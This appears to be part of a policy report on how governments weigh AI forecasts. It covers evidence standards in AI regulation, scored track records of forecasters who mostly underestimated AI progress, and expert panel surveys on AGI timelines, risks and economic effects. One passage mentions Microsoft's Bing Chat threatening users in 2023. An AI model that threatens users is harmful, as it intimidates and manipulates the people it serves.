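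Some preparations are worthwhile on any AGI timeline, such as hiring technical staff and building the capacity to test models. Others make sense only if AGI is near, or only if it is far off. Sarma and colleagues want governments to be open about which is which and to respond to different evidence in different fields. Security measures should follow what models can demonstrably do, including models that companies have not yet released. Help for displaced workers can follow observed job losses, provided the government has already set up the systems to deliver it.

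They also recommend triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software engineering projects on their own or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean that planners who had assumed AGI was far off should reconsider.

Neither example is ready to use. If an engineer checked on the system once a day, officials would have to decide whether the project still counted as autonomous. Half of AI research could mean half the working hours, half the tasks or half the spending, and the companies hold most of the data. The draft unemployment bill's threshold of 8.5% is much easier to apply.

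Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what such milestones mean, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose triggers that would start a review. However, a government can hold the review and carry on as before. An automatic rule would prevent that, but a faulty test could make it impose the wrong measure. A government could partly avoid both problems by deciding in advance who must carry out the review and by when, and by requiring ministers to explain in public any decision to change nothing.

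### What is lost without probabilities

Resources spent preparing for one scenario can't be used to prepare for another. Benjamin Friedman, a security scholar (not Jeffrey Friedman, Zeckhauser's co-author), makes this objection to the precautionary principle in an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He adds that preventing one danger can create new ones.

Suppose the agency faces 20 dangers like the power-grid one, all plausible and serious. Guarding against all of them would cost $200 million, while ignoring them all would cost an expected $120 million. If the first service studied all 20, the agency would buy six safeguards on average, and its expected total cost would fall to $102 million. Knowing only that all 20 dangers are plausible wouldn't help it choose which safeguards to buy.

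Planners who stop writing down probabilities still rely on them, because calling a scenario plausible means judging that its probability is above some level. If they don't state that level, nobody can check the judgement afterwards. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials and found that they tended to be overconfident. Friedman could not have measured this overconfidence if the officials had only called each event "plausible".

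Some probabilities may be too unreliable to use, however. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue this about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. Track records also wouldn't expose a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if an otherwise accurate forecaster never gave a probability below 1%, detecting this would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

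They would still use forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects. On extinction, they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on the essay that governments should also check that those policies are good enough if the risk is high.

Whether a government needs to estimate the probability of a harm depends on what the measure against it costs. A $100,000 test that would avert a $100 million loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%, so people who put it at 0.3% and people who put it at 12% can agree to run the test. Cheap, general preparations, such as testing capacity, therefore look sensible under many forecasts. An expensive measure, such as blocking a widely used model, may be justified at 12% but not at 0.3%. In that case, a government that leaves the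 model available because it refuses to estimate the risk is acting as if it had accepted the lower figure.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Legislators have had a version of this argument over "evidence-based AI policy". Calls for it multiplied in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of these calls came from critics of the bill, who implied that it was not based on evidence.

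*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples of appeals to evidence in debates over AI policy. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks, the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems.

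Waiting can be sensible, because a badly designed rule may burden start-ups more than large companies, and nobody can count the research it discourages. But a government that waits for more information accepts the risk in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile if the evidence is likely to arrive soon and could change the decision, and if little harm is likely before then. A government that always demands strong evidence before acting ignores these conditions. For example, a legislature that refused to act until a loss was more likely than not would reject the $10 million safeguard at a 40% chance of failure, even though the expected loss was $40 million.

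*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible standard, in which the evidence an assessor demands should depend on how severe and how reversible the harm is, and on what alternatives exist. If the evidence allows several credible readings, the assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under all of them. If so, they can act without settling which reading is correct.

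Casper and colleagues also object that the evidence legislators are waiting for may never come. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers, many of whom the companies employ or fund, tend to study what is easy to measure. A clean safety record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Companies may also have a reason not to look for dangers, since lawyers commonly warn them against putting risks in writing.

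Casper and colleagues respond by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Limited evidence may justify delaying a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place, while the US and the UK had one each.

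They call the downside of registration practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That may be true of one form, but 15 requirements add up, especially if a small developer has to pay for outside assessments. The benefit also depends on whether officials have the staff and powers to act on the reports they receive. If officials would do the same thing whatever the reports contained, the reports are worth no more than a forecast of 5% or 7% was to the agency.

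One target of their criticism is a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. In 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group set out how policy could generate evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, monitor harms afterwards, and protect independent researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favour if-then rules, which fix the response to particular evidence in advance. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can then still agree on what to do if it does.

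The two groups now recommend many of the same measures, but they still differ in emphasis over costly restrictions when a danger is serious and the evidence is thin. Reporting rules also bear on that disagreement, because a legislature has a better case for delaying a ban if a disclosure law will produce good evidence within a year. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have a particularly strong reason to support laws that would produce it.

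### Deciding, thinking and justifying

The agency in the example wants the answer before it chooses, but governments don't always use research that way. Building on work by Carol Weiss and others in the 1970s, political scientists distinguish instrumental use, in which research helps settle a decision, from conceptual use, in which it changes how people think about a problem, and symbolic use, in which officials cite it to justify a choice they have already made.

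If the agency buys the safeguard because the forecast is 13%, that is instrumental use. If an official reads the same study and starts asking which other systems could fail in the same way, that is conceptual use, even if the budget stays the same for years. A minister who had already promised the safeguard, and would have ignored a forecast of 3%, might quote the 13% in a speech. That is symbolic use, and the information had no value for the minister's own decision.

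Symbolic use can still serve a purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people an explanation when they restrict their freedom, and the research a minister cites may persuade undecided legislators. But people can also use the lack of research to justify inaction. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco. Green had helped run the company's campaign against public health measures, but later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

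Regulators receive a lot of research from people who want a particular result. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that organisations cite in public comments on AI rules in the US. It distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice towards the policy they favour, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the range of options. An advocate's evidence may be accurate, but a regulator who relied on it alone could miss a better option.

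A citation in a law or a speech is compatible with all three uses. To tell whether the research changed the decision, an observer would need to know what the official intended beforehand and whether the opposite finding would have led to a different choice. Few officials will volunteer that they would have made the same choice anyway. Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly varying the findings they show to officials, but they will probably still miss most conceptual use, which may affect a different decision years later.

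## Scored track records of people who predicted AI progress

An agency that doubts a forecaster can check how their earlier predictions turned out. Researchers have long kept such records for wars and elections, and since about 2019 for AI too. In most of the AI records, even people who were very good at predicting politics expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Top forecasters against experts

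Superforecasters owe part of their reputation to a leak to the Washington Post, which said that the best amateurs had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, traces the claim to an unpublished study that reported a gap of 35%. The researchers had weighted the amateurs' forecasts by past accuracy and made other adjustments that improved them. The analysts' forecasts came from a market, which weighted each analyst by how confident they felt at the time. A fairer comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which could have been chance. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from the weighting and adjustments, which an agency could apply to its own analysts' forecasts.

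The forecasting company Hypermind compared people's forecasts on 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had all chosen to forecast, so ordinary experts might have done worse. Leech and Yagudin still think the best forecasters beat experts who have no training in probability by 10% or more. Yagudin helps run a forecasting group, so he had no obvious motive to understate forecasters' advantage. Leech and Yagudin add that hardly anyone has compared top forecasters with top experts, and that generalists may do badly in a field like research mathematics, where they would not understand the questions.

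### Forecasts that were too slow

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned one of the first large sets of AI forecasts in 2019. Metaculus users answered 111 questions, looking from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Some questions had little to do with AI progress, such as those about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Overall, the crowd did only slightly better than if it had spread its probability evenly over the whole range of answers, and much worse than it did on the site's other numerical questions.

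The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests from 2021 to 2023 to forecast benchmark results, and models again did better than forecasters expected. The result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was at the far upper end of the range they had thought possible. Sarma and colleagues report that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most and had not improved by the second year, although machine learning researchers had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts did worse than forecasters.

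The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a better comparison. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the Institute scored the 38 questions that had answers by September 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

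| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all the tournament's short-run questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, but it didn't happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and that optimism turned out to be right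 for AI.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the medians still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

Some forecasters got the benchmarks about right. In a survey by the AI Digest, a project that tracks AI progress, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, says the respondents were mostly junior people working in AI, and that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

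| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
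| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first FrontierMath figure is a less reliable starting point than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 24% while the survey was open. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they might draw attention to their models' hacking abilities.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. The starting figure they were given was also out of date, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion still yields only $19.2 billion. Respondents also put only a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They had doubted that a model could give much help to people with little training.

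Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

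Todd made these forecasts on a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and his were bolder than most. The panel's median expert expected 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent batch of problems soon after the survey closed. On FrontierMath, though, the AI Digest's respondents did much better than Todd, even though they had less information because they predicted before he did. They forecast a higher score than his, for a date a year earlier.

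In most of his other comparisons, progress was also faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and it was $100 billion by July. But most forecasters, Todd among them, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

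Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, found a milder version of the pattern when she scored ten predictions of her own. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one at about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by August AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, and several systems had perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. Progress in logistics was roughly what she had expected, and no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

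### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. He himself gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

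On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, proved by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with the company's Claude models. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

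A forecast of 5% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. One such miss is little evidence of poor calibration, since one in twenty of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen. It is harder to attribute to chance when considered with the Olympiad and FrontierMath forecasts and the researchers' forecast of 2054.

Yet some of the people who gave low probabilities may end up with excellent scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland forecasts whether AI will solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute has recognised it, and Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland worked out that a solution would have to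 appear by the end of 2025 to be recognised by the end of 2027, so he gave a 2% chance of recognition by then. If the rules hold, the question will resolve "no" and his Brier score will be 0.0004, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. A legislator who took the 2% as an estimate of what AI could do in mathematics would have been badly misled.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter still, requiring the AI to operate independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. As of June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents but did not contribute as specialists, so someone may have to rule on whether the agents operated independently. Willison (2026) also describes a dispute over credit, in which Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been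 working with Alpöge on related problems, made a complaint against OpenAI.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. It begins with impressive but unreliable AI agents in 2025. In 2027 AI takes over all coding at the leading company, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent. The story contains many numbers, so readers can check it against events.

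Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* divides the speed of real progress by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that AI companies would be valued at $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and took six months to reach $500 billion, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

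Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual predictions already gave 75%, but they preferred to average over categories so that a topic with many predictions would not dominate. The figure also depends on which forecast they treat as the prediction. The length of coding task that AI can handle was growing at 1.04 times the pace of their model's central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

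At 65% of the pace, the events that the scenario puts in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected them somewhat later, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow. Todd points out that the scenario showed the course its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later.

Even so, *AI 2027* was closer than many cautious forecasts. Todd, for example, expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% in 2030, and it was 94% after 13 months, so progress was at least four times as fast as he predicted. That was one of his worst misses, but it was a much larger error than that of *AI 2027*, where progress was 65% or 75% as fast as predicted. By 2026, *AI 2027* had also underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue rate at $38 billion in September, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

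Other forecasters predicted events that did happen, but later than they expected. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. This was graded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The predictions were weakest on investment and geopolitics, where they received 38% of the available credit, compared with 75% on products and company behaviour. They were made without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident or just preferred risky predictions.

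### Why good forecasters fell short

Forecasters of politics usually start from how often similar events have happened and depart from that rate only for a good reason. This works because most governments survive the year and most feared wars don't start. Predicting no change did so well in the 2022 tournament for the same reason, since many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Mayland reasoned this way about the Millennium problems, which had been open for about a century on average. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven. But no AI system could do research mathematics in those years, so the historical rate was weak evidence of what such systems would do.

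Forecasters can use recent AI progress instead, but they have to decide which trend to extend. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued, and about half of his early forecasts turned out too low.

He also thinks he misread the scale. He writes that, on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so near the top it makes more sense to look at the odds of a correct answer. FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 40% between late 2024 and the end of 2025 multiplied those odds by about 33. The same increase again would give 96% at the end of 2026, very close to what happened. Few trends are this tidy, and it is much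 easier to choose the right scale afterwards. Still, a forecaster who added percentage points would have seen the benchmark as less than half solved at the end of 2025, even though the trend in the odds put it about a year from the top.

Knowledge of the field also matters. Mayland gave a 40% chance of a recognised solution by 2030, twice the panel's median, largely because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland suspected that other panellists had missed or discounted the remark. OpenAI solved a Millennium problem about 20 months after Hassabis's remark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting AI progress, and that superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on simple questions such as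 who will win an election. But expertise is only a partial remedy. The tournament's experts gave the AI outcomes an average of 25%, and the researchers who said 2054 had all published at leading conferences.

### Correlated questions and selected forecasts

According to Alexander, some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. The tournament's results are more compatible with that view than they seem, because the same advances in language models drove all four AI outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which is too small to put down to bad luck. If they were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the others, the implied chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, and the forecasts amount to one bad miss rather than four.

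More questions would help only if their outcomes depended on different factors. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all test mathematics, where AI has improved unusually fast. Cotra warns that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Tasks such as planning a wedding are harder to specify and to score.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the results toward underestimates. A forecast of 32% by December can be shown to be too low in September, but it can't be shown to be too high until December has passed. Todd scored his 2026 forecasts in October and Cotra scored hers in August, so both were bound to find underestimates first. Todd thinks his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The bias can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath,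 but it could make a modest tendency to underestimate progress look universal.

The choice of which forecasts to grade matters at least as much. Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public claims about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. One of the failures was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both findings can be correct, because many of the loudest claims are extreme. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo also had a stake in the results, since Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. All three published embarrassing errors, which counts in their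 favour, but measuring an overall error rate requires a list of forecasts fixed before the results were known.

Benchmark forecasts are also the wrong ones to score for most policy questions. A labour ministry cares about jobs, and the forecasters who underestimated programming scores were right that employment would not yet have changed much. The AI Digest's respondents predicted FrontierMath scores almost exactly, but expected half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. If an official raised every AI forecast to correct for past underestimates, many predictions of test scores would improve, but some predictions about society would get worse.

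The scores also don't help much with the largest disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions correlated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so an official could not use the scores to decide whose estimates to believe.

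## Surveys and expert panels on what AI will do

Officials can learn from surveys what experts currently think and how much they disagree, but not whose long-range estimates are right. The results also depend on how the questions are worded and who replies.

For years the most widely cited figures came from the AI Impacts survey. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2025. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job. Perhaps respondents asked about occupations pictured a whole job, with its clients and responsibilities, while those asked about tasks pictured something more like a test. Journalists could have used the same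 survey to report that researchers expected full automation in about 25 years or in almost a century.

The format of the answer also affects survey estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference that a larger sample would not have closed.

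### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

In June 2025 the Institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), where Todd made his forecasts. To recruit the experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) listed people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Invitees could recommend others. In the first three monthly surveys, or waves, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes.

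Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and resolution criteria. When the answer is a quantity, panellists usually give a central estimate, a low estimate that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. This lets the researchers separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A quarter of the experts had central estimates of 9% or less, and a quarter had central estimates of 30% or more. Individual experts were also unsure, with typical low and high estimates of 9% and 28%. Across all questions of this kind, disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation.

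The Institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually. If the same people answer each time, a change in the results means they have changed their minds. But some drop out, and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third.

Many questions about AI will have no answer for decades, or will never have one that anyone can look up. Where good data exist, the Institute uses them to settle the question. Otherwise, it plans to ask the panellists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. It may also reward panellists for predicting one another's forecasts, though it did not do this in the first three waves. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested such a method, called reciprocal scoring. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict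 other forecasters' answers and others to predict real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive.

That result is encouraging, but a panellist who expected a sudden advance in AI, and expected the others to miss it, would earn more by predicting their mistaken forecast than by forecasting the advance. This is a serious drawback in a field where most forecasters have underestimated progress.

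### Timelines and risks

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

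The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (These figures are approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

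Superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. In the first three survey waves, however, superforecasters had predicted less progress than experts in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%.

The Institute also repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Participants answered on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

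In the ninth wave, in May and June, panellists forecast major harms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

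| Catastrophe caused by AI | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which matches the forecasts for the two later dates, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. These are conditional forecasts, not causal ones, so they don't show how much a policy that slowed AI would reduce the risk.

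Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't count as the event being forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models. Anyone who read the forecast as the chance of a government blocking any model, released or not, would have thought this was probably years away.

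The tenth wave, in June and July, was about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The corresponding forecasts for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. But most groups expect average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 out of 10, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances.

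### Why experts disagree about the economy

Two economists might disagree about future growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate these explanations. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

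Respondents first forecast the US economy, taking everything into account. They then gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030 and repeated their economic forecasts for each one. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

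| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists expected substantial progress in AI but little change from the recent growth rate of about 2.4% a year. Many pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and others cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

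About 62% of American adults are now in the labour force. The economists' median forecast was that this would fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress was slow, and to 55% if it was rapid. The difference is roughly 10 million jobs, although Karger and colleagues caution that it isn't a clean estimate of AI's causal effect. The range around these medians was wide. The economists' combined forecasts for rapid progress implied about a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults would be in the labour force.

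The study found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would progress. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose growth will be 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise. An economist who gives rapid progress a 7% chance expects average growth of 2.57%, and one who gives it a 20% chance expects 2.70%, so their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress hardly changes their forecasts. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one thinks growth would stay at 2.5% and the other thinks it would rise to 7%. Their overall forecasts are then 2.5% and 3.1%, a wider gap than in the first case.

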